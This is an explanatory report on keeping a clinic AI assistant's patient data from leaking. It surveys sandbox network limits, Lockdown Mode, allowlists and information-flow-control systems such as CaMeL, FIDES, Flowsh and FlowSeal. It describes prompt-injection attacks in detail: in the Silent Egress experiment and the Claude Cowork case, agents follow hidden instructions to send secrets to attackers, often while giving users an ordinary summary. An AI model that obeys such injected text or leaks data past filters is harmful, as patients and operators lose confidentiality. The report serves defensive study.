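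Vercel puts a container inside a small virtual machine. In announcing a $1 million contest to break out, Vercel (2026) says it counts only the virtual machine as a security boundary and treats the container as a convenience for developers. Through the contest, a researcher found a flaw in the Linux kernel that let code in a virtual machine read the host's memory. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), the researcher did most of the reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol, kernel developers have merged a fix, and nobody is known to have used the flaw in an attack.

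Even a perfect virtual machine doesn't prevent leaks if its network is open. Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that a hostile program doesn't need to escape if it can send whatever it can read to an outside server. Vercel's own sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default.

### Sandboxes with no network access

The simplest setting blocks every outgoing connection. It suits work that needs no outside service, such as sorting appointment data or drawing charts from test results. It doesn't cut off the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers, and disconnecting that too is a much bigger step.

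A "no network" setting may still let a program look up site names, which can leak data. A lookup normally ends at a server chosen by the name's owner, so text placed in the name reaches the owner even if the program never opens a page. Vercel's strictest setting blocks lookups for this reason. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* describes an Amazon product whose "Sandbox" mode still allowed lookups, and warns customers not to treat that mode as a complete block.

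Anthropic's published software for sandboxing agents failed to enforce its network limits when the list of permitted sites was empty, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. An operator who permitted no sites could therefore end up with an open connection. Anthropic has fixed the bug. On Vercel, an empty list blocks everything, but if a customer permits a range of private addresses and names no sites, the sandbox can still look up any domain name on the internet. The clinic can catch mistakes like these by running a harmless program in the sandbox that tries to look up a domain name and open a page.

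Network access can also change during a task. The clinic could open the connection to download the latest drug reference, close it, and only then load a patient's record. Vercel's firewall can switch settings without restarting the sandbox. A malicious instruction in the download could still affect the assistant's later work, but the assistant would have no open connection for sending out the record.

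### Cached pages and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

A system can also search the web without contacting the sites it reads, as ChatGPT does in Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the mode in February for organisations, including customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

Normally, when ChatGPT requests a page, the site's server receives the full address. If an injected instruction causes the model to add a patient's diagnosis to the address of a page on an attacker's site, the attacker can read it in the server's log, even if the page doesn't exist. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of pages instead, and no live request leaves the network that OpenAI controls, so the attacker's server never receives the address.

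The drawback is that a stored copy may be out of date or missing. A doctor who uses Lockdown Mode to look up a drug could miss a safety warning published that morning.

Data can also leave by routes other than browsing, and OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists those that the setting blocks or restricts. Lockdown Mode turns off deep research, in which ChatGPT carries out a long series of searches, and agent mode, in which it acts on websites. ChatGPT also can't retrieve images from the web or download files to analyse, and users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, its editing tool. People can still upload their own files.

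On its help page, OpenAI warns of distorted answers, as mentioned earlier, and says that data could still leak through connected apps, combinations of features that it hasn't foreseen, or new techniques. Lockdown Mode doesn't apply to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which has its own controls for permitted sites and types of request. Nor does it affect memory, the sharing of a conversation, or whether OpenAI may train on that conversation. On a personal account, the user can switch it off for a single chat.

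Apps are likely to be the main gap for a clinic. In a managed workspace, Lockdown Mode doesn't turn off every app, because some work depends on them. The administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing any app the organisation doesn't trust. It also advises against allowing actions that change something in a trusted app, unless the administrator is sure an attacker can't see the result. For example, an attacker could see a slot being booked and freed on a public appointment page. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, though it can bring more confidential data into the conversation.

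Simon Willison approved of the design described in *OpenAI Help* (2026) because the limits are fixed rules and don't depend on an AI system that a clever attack could fool. He also concluded that if people with sensitive data need this setting, ChatGPT without it doesn't protect them robustly against a determined attacker. OpenAI says that most users don't need it.

### An experiment with allowlists

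Some tasks need a live service, such as a hospital's booking system, and can't rely on stored copies. The usual solution is an allowlist, which permits connections to listed destinations and refuses all others. *Silent Egress*, a 2026 paper by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, compares an allowlist with instructions to the model and with several filters.

In one study, an agent ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, with invented confidential data, such as an API key, in its context. The user's message was always "summarize this page". Before the model answered, the software automatically fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the context. The page contained an instruction, presented as a routine check, to send the confidential data to an attacker's server in a web request.

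The researchers varied which of four parts of the page contained the instruction, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction was to send the data whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and a request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1 per cent). In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

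In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the user got an ordinary summary with no sign of the leak. A classifier that checked only the assistant's answers would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

Asking for the data all at once worked in 238 of 240 runs. Asking for it in pieces worked in only 185 of 240, probably because the model lost track of the longer instructions. The figures for how much data got out in pieces are less reliable. Lan and colleagues report that confidential text appeared in the first request in 26 per cent of these runs and somewhere in the first three requests in 16 per cent, but under their definition the second figure can't be lower than the first.

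They then tested defences against one of the most effective attacks, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs with a recorded attempt to send data | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters around web text | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
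| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The model followed instructions from web content in 20 of 30 runs, even though the hardened system prompt prohibited it. The delimiters marking the page's text as untrusted data made no difference on their own. Adding them to the hardened prompt reduced leaks from 20 to 17, which could easily be chance.

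With the allowlist, the attack still made the model try to send the data in every run, as it had with no defence. No data got out, because the attacker's address wasn't among the four permitted domains.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the data was readable in the context and, except in the hardened versions, the system prompt explained only how to use tools. Lan and colleagues suspect that stronger models could be even more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they tested only this one model. The results described earlier for newer models mostly suggest the opposite, so the leak rates of 100 and 66.7 per cent are weak evidence of how an assistant built on a current model would behave.

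The allowlist result generalizes better to other models, because the list works the same way with any model. But the test was an easy one, because the researchers deliberately gave the attacker a domain that no company would approve. They warn that a real attacker could use a hacked legitimate site, or a trusted site that redirects visitors elsewhere.

### A leak through an approved destination

Claude Cowork's allowlist worked as designed but still let files leak. The product can't function without contacting Anthropic's servers, so their address was on the list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the attacker's key to upload them. The proxy allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic, and didn't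 check whose account would receive the files.

Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that intercepts requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those that carry the session's own token. The proxy also blocks certain request settings that would make the servers fetch material from elsewhere.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's servers couldn't do this filtering because requests from Cowork can't be distinguished there from requests from any other customer's program. Vercel keeps its firewall outside the virtual machine so that hostile code can't tamper with it, and a proxy inside may be easier to attack. Anthropic does enforce some of Cowork's other limits from outside the virtual machine.

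Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as granting every function that anyone can reach at that destination, whereas it used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. If the clinic allows a file-storage company's address so that the assistant can fetch scanned letters, the assistant can also upload letters to any account at that company. If the clinic allows a public search engine, the assistant can run searches that include a patient's name. One example in Vercel's documentation allows every address ending in google.com, which would include Google's file storage and web forms.

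Tuttle recommends allowing a single storage folder rather than a whole cloud provider, because narrower entries grant less access. Even then, the firewall may not be able to tell which site a request will reach, because it reads the name given at the start of the connection, and the encrypted request can name a different site on the same servers. Many hosting companies reject such a mismatch, but Vercel's firewall doesn't by default. Vercel suggests allowing addresses that serve one purpose and share their servers with nothing else.

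An approved server can also pass data on. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that researchers at the start-up AIR had used a flaw in Vercel Sandbox to send data through an approved server to an unapproved one, and that Vercel had told them it needed time to find a fix. Vercel does not appear to have announced one since.

Allowlists are still useful despite these weaknesses, because an attacker who could once have used any server on the internet now has to find a suitable function at one of a few addresses. GitLab (2026) argues that existing network controls still work on agents, but that organisations need to draw up their lists more carefully because capable agents can find connections that the people who wrote the lists didn't anticipate. For each address on its list, the clinic should ask what data someone with an account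 at that service could receive.

### Limits on operations and accounts

To check more than the destination, the proxy has to read the request, which encryption normally prevents. Vercel and another cloud company, Cloudflare (2026), solve this by creating a certificate authority for each sandbox and having programs in the sandbox trust it. The proxy can then stand in for the website, decrypt the request, check it, and open a second encrypted connection to the real site. Vercel does this only for sites where the customer has asked for it.

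The proxy can now limit the type of request. A GET request asks for a page, and a POST request submits data. If the clinic permits only GET requests to the drug reference, the assistant can read articles but can't post a comment or upload a file. This limit is useful at a site the clinic trusts, but it would do little against a server the attacker controls, because the address in a GET request can also contain confidential text.

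The proxy can also control which account a request uses. Like the credential vault described earlier, it can add the clinic's key after the request leaves the sandbox. If it does this for every request to a site, it replaces any key the agent put in the same part of the request. An upload meant for an attacker's account would then go to the clinic's account. This would prevent a leak like Cowork's, as long as the service doesn't accept keys in another part of the request.

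These rules are easy to get wrong because they don't block the requests they don't match. If the clinic writes a rule that adds its key to POST requests for one part of a booking service, Vercel's firewall still sends other requests to that service unchanged, including any that carry an attacker's key. To block those requests, the administrator has to add a final rule that rejects whatever the earlier rules didn't match. Rules of this sort also have no effect on connections to Postgres databases, where the firewall can check only the destination.

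### Inspecting the content of a request

A proxy that can read a request can also search it for confidential data. Vercel lets customers send requests through their own proxy, which could remove sensitive fields, log the request, or refuse it. The clinic's proxy could compare outgoing text with the clinic's patient list and block a web search that includes a patient's full name, whereas an allowlist that includes the search engine would let the search through.

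Searching for exact text works best against carelessness. A model that follows an attacker's instructions can abbreviate the name, translate it or encode it. Lan and colleagues tested a filter for words such as "password" and "api_key", and another that looks for random-looking text, as keys and passwords usually are. The second filter measures the entropy of each value in the address,

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

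where p(c) is the share of the value's characters that are the character c. The more evenly a value spreads over many different characters, the higher its entropy. The filter blocked values longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4 bits.

A value of n characters has an entropy of at most log₂ n bits, which is 4 bits for 16 characters, so this filter can't block anything of 16 characters or fewer. It also wouldn't block the paper's example of a 20-character key, which has an entropy of only about 3.85 bits because several of its characters repeat. A lower threshold would catch more keys but also more harmless addresses.

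No data got past either filter in the experiment, but the model also made fewer attempts to send it when a filter was in place. It tried in all 30 runs with no defence, in 7 with the keyword filter, and in none with the entropy filter. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when a filter checks for it. Yet the filter checks a request only after the model has written it, and nothing in their description would have told the model that a filter was there. Until the drop in attempts is explained, these results are poor evidence that the filters work.

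A medical record is harder to filter than a key because a diagnosis is written in ordinary words. Confidential data can also be split across several requests, each of which can look harmless, so Lan and colleagues recommend limiting the number of requests in a session and examining them together. They doubt that asking the user to approve every request would help, because few people could tell a genuine connection check from a false one.

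The clinic can set a firmer limit by restricting what a request can contain. Suppose the drug reference has 2,000 pages, and the proxy accepts only the exact addresses of those pages. A single request can then carry at most log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits, not counting its timing, and only the operator of the drug reference receives it. The assistant can no longer send free-text queries, but it may not need them to check drug interactions.

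A request for a web page about an HIV drug may reveal a patient's diagnosis even when no attacker is involved. A filtering proxy can't tell whether the drug's name came from a doctor's general question or from a patient's medication list, because the two requests are identical.

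## Rules that follow the data from source to destination

Information flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, works out a label for anything derived from it, and checks that label before the data go anywhere new. Unlike a proxy, software that tracks where a drug's name came from in this way could allow a doctor's general question about the drug but refuse a search based on a patient's medication list.

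The clinic's assistant could then keep access to the records and the web, and the software would refuse only transfers that would disclose confidential information. An allowlist can't be this selective because it either always permits a site or always blocks it. Kim, Trampert and colleagues point out in *Flowsh* (2026) that the first option is insecure and the second is too restrictive.

### Labels, Bell–LaPadula and noninterference

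The simplest scheme has two labels, L (low) for public data and H (high) for confidential data. The notation a ⊑ b means that data labelled a may flow to a place labelled b, so L ⊑ H holds and H ⊑ L doesn't. When a program mixes data, the result takes the least strict label that is at least as strict as every input's label. This label is called the join, written ⊔, so mixing public and confidential data gives L ⊔ H = H.

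A list of the people who may read the data makes a more useful label. Someone may read a mixture only if they may read everything in it, so the join of two lists is their intersection. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. For a text derived from both, the label is

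{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Rules for using such labels go back to 1973, when David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned the US Department of Defense's policy on classified documents into a mathematical model. Let λ(s) be the clearance of a subject s, which can be a person or a program, and λ(o) the label of an object o, such as a file. The Bell–LaPadula model has two main rules:

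- No reading up: s may read o only if λ(o) ⊑ λ(s).
- No writing down: s may write to o only if λ(s) ⊑ λ(o).

The rule against reading up keeps a receptionist out of psychotherapy notes, much as an ordinary permission check does. The rule against writing down restricts people and programs that are allowed to read the data. A program cleared for patient records can't write to a public web page, even to post the clinic's opening hours. This is crude, but it prevents an attacker who takes control of the program from using it to publish a record.

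Some information eventually has to move to a lower classification level, so Bell and LaPadula exempted certain "trusted subjects" from the second rule. A deliberate, authorised release to a lower level is called declassification.

The two rules cover only the reads and writes that the system recognises as such, so a program could obey both and still signal through a covert channel. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter standard called noninterference, under which confidential inputs make no difference to public outputs. Let M₁ =_L M₂ mean that two states of a computer's memory have the same public part. A deterministic program P satisfies noninterference if, for every M₁ and M₂,

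M₁ =_L M₂ implies P(M₁) =_L P(M₂).

An outsider watching such a program would see the same thing whether a patient had HIV or hay fever. Few useful programs meet this standard. A login screen doesn't, because its response depends on a secret password. Neither does a program that publishes how many of the clinic's patients have diabetes.

Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too strict for agents because it would essentially forbid any tool call that might write public data after a call that might have read confidential data. They aim instead for explicit secrecy, which stops confidential data from flowing into public outputs but lets the data influence which action the agent chooses. Suppose the assistant books an oncology slot on a shared calendar if a note mentions a tumour, and a physiotherapy slot if it doesn't. Explicit secrecy allows both bookings because neither contains anything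 taken from the note, but anyone who can see the calendar can guess whether the note mentions a tumour.

### A patient's note, a web page and an insurer

Suppose a doctor asks the assistant whether a patient's dizziness could be a side effect, and then asks it to tell the patient's insurer about the follow-up appointment. The software gives the context a two-part label. The first part lists who may read the context, and the second, called an integrity label, records whether any of the text came from an untrusted source.

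| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor asks about the drug | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| The assistant opens a public web page | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, anyone may read |
| The assistant opens the patient's note | Trusted, treating staff only | Untrusted, treating staff only |
| The assistant writes to the insurer | Untrusted, treating staff only | The software refuses to send the message |

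The context takes the stricter value for each part of the label. The message inherits that label because the model wrote it with the note in its context. The label allows only the treating staff to receive the message, so the software blocks it from going to the insurer. The software doesn't read the message to decide this, so rewording it wouldn't get it through.

The assistant has to request the web page before it opens the note. If it opened the note first, the software would have to refuse the request, because requesting a page also sends text to an outsider.

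The insurer needs the date of the appointment, so the clinic can write a declassification rule for that one field. The software copies the date from the booking system into a fixed message and adds the insurer to the message's list of readers. The software shouldn't let the model supply the date, because the model's choice among 250 working days could encode any of more than 200 diagnoses.

### How CaMeL and FIDES build this into an agent

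An ordinary agent reads everything in one context, so the software has to assume that everything the agent has read influenced every sentence it writes. Once the agent has read one web page and one patient's note, almost every useful action breaks a rule, and the agent can't undo having read them. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, build on Willison's 2023 proposal to keep risky data out of the context of the model that plans the work.

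*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the original works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that says which tools to call and what to pass to them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If a step requires a model to read untrusted text, such as finding a phone number in a letter, a "quarantined" model without tools does the reading. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the privileged model never sees it.
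4. Every value carries tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the tags and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the letter might make the quarantined model return the wrong number, but it can't add a step to the program. The tags deal with the remaining danger that a program with the correct steps passes data to someone who shouldn't receive it.

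FIDES is more flexible. It hides a value in a variable only if the value would make the context's label stricter. The planning model can open the variable later, but the context then takes on the stricter label. The planning model can also ask a quarantined model a question about the variable, and the answer has to fit a fixed format. For example, the clinic's assistant could ask whether a patient's message requests an appointment. A yes or no carries only one bit, so the clinic's policy could let the assistant act on it. The quarantined model could then extract the preferred date into another variable for the booking tool, and the planning model would never read the message.

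Costa and colleagues describe two policies. One permits a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it, and the other permits a transfer only if every recipient may read the data. An operator can require outgoing messages to satisfy both policies or just one. Requiring just one still prevents theft by prompt injection, because a message influenced by untrusted data can go only to recipients who may read its contents. But it doesn't prevent leaks caused by the model's own mistakes. For example, an assistant that has read only a trusted note about a patient could still type the patient's name into a public search engine. Kim and colleagues, whose later system also requires just one, say that always checking whether recipients may read the data would catch such leaks but could require more approvals and let the agent finish fewer tasks unaided.

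### What the checks stopped and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks such as paying bills, booking travel and sending messages. With GPT-4o as the model, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none with the checks on.

The zero confirms that the checks work when the labels are right, but the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A clinic doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will choose, so it may not do as well.

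The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent working under the same checks, but it completed about 30 percentage points fewer of the 97 tasks than the unprotected agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also puts the loss from FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30 per cent.

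Part of the loss occurred because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. A better model can't recover all of the loss, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, object to the comparison itself. They argue that unprotected agents in real products usually ask a person before doing anything consequential, so a benchmark that lets them act alone makes them look better than they are. The researchers would rather count how many approvals each design needs to finish the same work.

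CaMeL also has gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, acknowledges that the interpreter can miss information that passes through a branch in the program. Suppose the program sets a variable to "routine" and changes it to "urgent" if a note mentions chest pain. If the note doesn't, the variable keeps its original value and tag, even though "routine" now reveals that the note doesn't mention chest pain. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports further gaps in CaMeL and presents an agent with a formally verified interpreter, tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

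Even a perfect interpreter would not prevent every danger. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) review agent defences in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* and credit CaMeL with fully enforcing rules on data flow, but they point out that it doesn't protect the model's judgement. For example, a referral letter that exaggerates a patient's symptoms could get the patient an earlier appointment without any forbidden transfer of data. CaMeL also assumes that tools do only what their descriptions state.

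Writing the program in advance is harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the program has to allow for whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the optimised plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

### Successors in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that the model can avoid plans that the checks would block. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions separately, but the endorsement also covers any instruction in the email that the user overlooked. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

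*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) deals with agents that remember earlier work. In its example, an agent reads a fraudulent invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user tells it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores each result with its label and shows the planning model only a description of the result. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2 per cent succeeded on a version with linked requests. But switching on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent on the linked version. The checks mostly rejected plans that used outside data in an important action, which is also necessary for paying a genuine invoice.

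Kim and colleagues' Flowsh, published in November, applies labels to the shell, the program through which agents run typed commands. A short command can start other programs and open files that it never names, so nobody can reliably predict its effects. Flowsh watches which files and websites the command actually uses and combines their labels. It keeps file changes in a temporary layer until the command has finished and passed the check. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be recalled. Labels stay attached to files, so a summary of a patient's record is still labelled confidential when a later session opens it.

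The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each. In the attack tests, they assumed that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote from the moment the attacker's text reached it. The result therefore doesn't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection. Without any human approvals, all 51 attacks succeeded in an unrestricted sandbox, and none of 40 succeeded against Flowsh.

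Whether Flowsh could finish the ordinary work depended on the data involved:

| Data the task required | Completed with approvals | Completed without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted only | 18 of 18 runs | 18 of 18 runs |
| Some untrusted, all public | 6 of 6 runs | 6 of 6 runs |
| Some untrusted, some confidential | 21 of 27 runs | 6 of 27 runs |

Much of the clinic's work would fall in the last row, since answering a patient's message often means combining an outsider's text with a record. With approvals, Flowsh completed 88.2 per cent of all runs and requested approval 1.2 times per completed task. An unrestricted sandbox that requested approval for every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe completed 96.1 per cent, with 6.7 requests per completed task. Flowsh therefore needs far fewer human approvals, but it can't replace them for tasks that mix outsiders' text with confidential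 records.

### FlowSeal

These systems were built mainly against prompt injection. The attacks that defeated SPR-D2 used none, and relied on drawing the agent into what looked like ordinary teamwork. Shim and colleagues designed FlowSeal to stop them by taking the final decision away from the model that the other party is talking to. It works as follows:

1. The user or the software registers each sensitive record with its text, its owner and the people who may receive it. The software can take this information from email senders, contact lists and document permissions, so the agent doesn't have to guess what is sensitive.
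2. As the agent works, a tracker notes which records it has read. A summary of two records needs permission for both.
3. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It lets the content through if the owner trusts the recipient, and refuses if the owner has blocked them.
4. If the recipient is on neither list, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the records that the recipient may not see. It answers with one word, SAFE or BLOCKED.
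5. After a refusal, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for consent.

The separate model performs the declassification. It doesn't see the conversation, so the other party can't tell it that the exchange is just teamwork. In Shim and colleagues' notation, the software permits a write of content c to destination d only if

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE,

where ℓ gives the label. They prove that protected data can't reach an unauthorised destination unless the separate model wrongly answers SAFE.

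The researchers measured the share of sensitive items that leaked, in per cent, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent:

| Type of attack | SPR-D2 | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work on a shared document | 52.2 | 0.5 |
| Conclusions from what the agent leaves unchanged | 75.6 | 2.3 |
| Request and disclosure on separate channels | 43.8 | 2.2 |

FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 per cent across these and five older sets of attacks. It leaked nothing on the live Gmail and Notion accounts where PrivacyChecker had failed. FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of harmless requests. The best of the five prompt-based defences, an earlier version of SPR-D2, completed 75.9 per cent but leaked 31.8 per cent in the shared-document attack.

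However, none of those harmless requests required confidential data. In another test, someone made a legitimate request for a sensitive record, and the owner was ready to consent. FlowSeal delivered the record in only 32.7 per cent of cases, while the four other defences delivered it in 61.0 to 85.6 per cent. Shim and colleagues found that agents using FlowSeal asked for consent less often. Failing to deliver records this often would be a serious drawback for a clinic, which spends much of its day sending confidential data to people who should have it.

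The researchers also removed parts of FlowSeal one at a time and repeated the shared-document attack. Without the code that intercepts writes, leakage rose from 0.5 to 28.4 per cent. When they replaced the separate model with a rule that always returned SAFE, leakage rose to 24.9 per cent. With a rule that always returned BLOCKED, the agent couldn't complete any harmless requests. FlowSeal therefore depends heavily on a language model's judgement, even though ordinary code controls when the model runs.

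Leakage rose to 8.8 per cent when Shim and colleagues removed the instructions that tell the agent how to cooperate with FlowSeal, although the interception and the separate model were still in place. This casts doubt on their claim that security doesn't depend on those instructions. Presumably the separate model misses some disclosures, and a cooperative agent gives it fewer to catch. The researchers say that the model sometimes fails to recognise paraphrased facts, and that an attacker might split a fact across several harmless-looking messages.

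The comparison with earlier systems is also incomplete. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, and they describe it as leaving enforcement to the language model. But in Costa and colleagues' paper, a fixed policy check outside the model decides whether each tool call goes ahead. FlowSeal's tests also leave out prompt injection, which FIDES was built to stop.

### Enforcing the rules in the network

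A hospital might run dozens of agents from different suppliers and be unable to modify any of them. Tran and colleagues propose enforcing the rules in the network rather than in the agents. Each agent would have a "sidecar", a separate program that handles all its messages, tool calls and outside requests. The sidecar could allow a request, redact it, refuse it or ask the user. A central control plane that the agents can't reach would write the policies and send them to the sidecars. The proposal is modeled on Ethane, a 2007 design in which one controller sets the rules for a company's network and simple switches enforce them.

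Agents would start with no permission to send anything. For each task, an agent would receive a capability, an unforgeable permission that specifies the destination, the type of data and the purpose. The clinic's assistant might receive one for sending appointment dates to a particular insurer to arrange payment. Whenever data moved from one agent or service to another, the sidecar would check the sender, the recipient, the task and the data's labels against the policy.

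The design combines fixed rules with judgement of context because Tran and colleagues consider neither sufficient alone. Fixed rules can't stop an agent from sharing too much with an approved insurer, and an attacker can manipulate the agent's own judgement. The sidecar would therefore apply the fixed rules in ordinary code and send doubtful cases to a separate "semantic engine", which would assess them based on the task, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions.

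The argument is sound, but the design has the same weak point as FlowSeal. The semantic engine may get some of its context from the agent, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate that context to get a bad transfer approved. The system also has to sort clear-cut requests from doubtful ones, and they leave open how to do this accurately. Checking incoming data would be harder still, because a hostile sender can omit or falsify the labels. The proposal includes no measurements, so the semantic engine's error rate is unknown.

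### Labels that are too strict or wrong

A join can make a label stricter but never looser. Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to read the records of three patients with different care teams and then draft next week's staff rota. The doctor may be the only person on all three lists of readers, so the software would block the doctor from sending the rota to anyone else, even if it contains nothing about the patients. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Eventually every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

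Labels are more precise when they cover smaller pieces of data. FIDES can label each field of an email separately, so a trusted date doesn't become untrusted because of the text beside it. Flowsh gives one label to a whole file and one to everything from a website, which is simpler but less precise. Costa and colleagues also mention research on identifying which messages influenced a model's answer and then regenerating the answer from those alone. The rota could then lose the patients' labels if their records hadn't influenced it.

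*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each source. The rota would score close to zero, so it could go to all staff. But an estimate can be wrong and, as Schroeder de Witt argued, even a tiny leak can do serious harm.

Labels can also be wrong from the start, and the software will then enforce the mistake. When Thornton and colleagues had models label documents, most of the models often got the list of permitted readers wrong. A safe default limits the damage when a label is missing. Flowsh can treat any unlabelled file as untrusted and readable only by the user, which leads to a refusal or a request for approval. FlowSeal, by contrast, protects only registered records, so a scanned letter that nobody registered could go to anyone the owner hadn't blocked.

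Declassification is the hardest part because a person or a model must approve every exception. FlowSeal relies on a model. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting their agent ask the user to declassify data, but decided against it because the right answer depends heavily on the situation. They have the user approve each transfer instead. Kim and colleagues' tests assumed a perfect approver, who refused every action that an attack had influenced and allowed everything else. Real users tend to approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's did, and Kim and colleagues say it is still unknown whether showing people where the data came from would help them decide better. A fixed rule like the one for the appointment date doesn't depend on a model's or a user's judgment each time, but the clinic can write such rules only for disclosures it has foreseen.

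FIDES and Flowsh also don't treat the model's provider as a recipient. Both assume that no adversary can observe what goes to the model or comes back. FlowSeal sends the separate model the full text of the protected records so that it can compare them with the agent's output. If these models run on a provider's servers, the patient's note leaves the clinic before the software checks any outgoing messages.

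## Running the system with no outside connection

A patient's note stays inside the clinic only if the model that processes it runs there too. If the clinic runs the model on its own machine and keeps that machine off every outside network, the machine is air-gapped. No provider receives the context, no search engine receives the patient's name, and a prompt injection can't send records out over a network. When Lampson called total isolation impractical in 1973, he was thinking of programs on a shared computer that constantly called one another. A language model has a lot of general knowledge in its weights and can run on one machine, so a clinic could now do useful work this way.

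An air gap does not prevent leaks inside the building. A disconnected assistant could still reveal a patient's chemotherapy to the receptionist, so the clinic would need its permission checks as much as before. Some people have also wrongly believed that their systems were air-gapped.

### What the clinic would need on its own premises

The clinic would first need the model's weights. Many leading models run only on servers that their developers or a cloud company control, so the clinic would need an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a developer willing to install a closed one. A model with N parameters, each stored in b bits, takes up about Nb/8 bytes. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has about 117 billion parameters at a little over 4 bits each, so it takes up roughly 60 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

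Everything the assistant used to fetch has to be on the isolated network as well: the drug reference, the treatment guidelines, the patient records and the software that searches them. Some programs also contact the internet on their own, for instance to check a licence or download a missing component, and may stop working behind an air gap. The clinic can find most of these programs by unplugging the network cable for a week before it loads any real records.

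Drug references go out of date, and software needs security fixes, so new files have to get in. A careful import might go like this:

1. A member of staff downloads the file on a separate, connected computer that holds no patient data.
2. That computer checks the publisher's digital signature, which shows who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since.
3. The clinic scans the file for known malware.
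4. Someone carries it across on a drive kept for imports, or sends it through a data diode, a link that physically works in one direction only.
5. Staff try it on a test machine, record who brought it in and then install it.

A common kind of data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. Nothing can travel back, not even the usual confirmation that a file arrived, so the sender has to send extra data to make up for errors.

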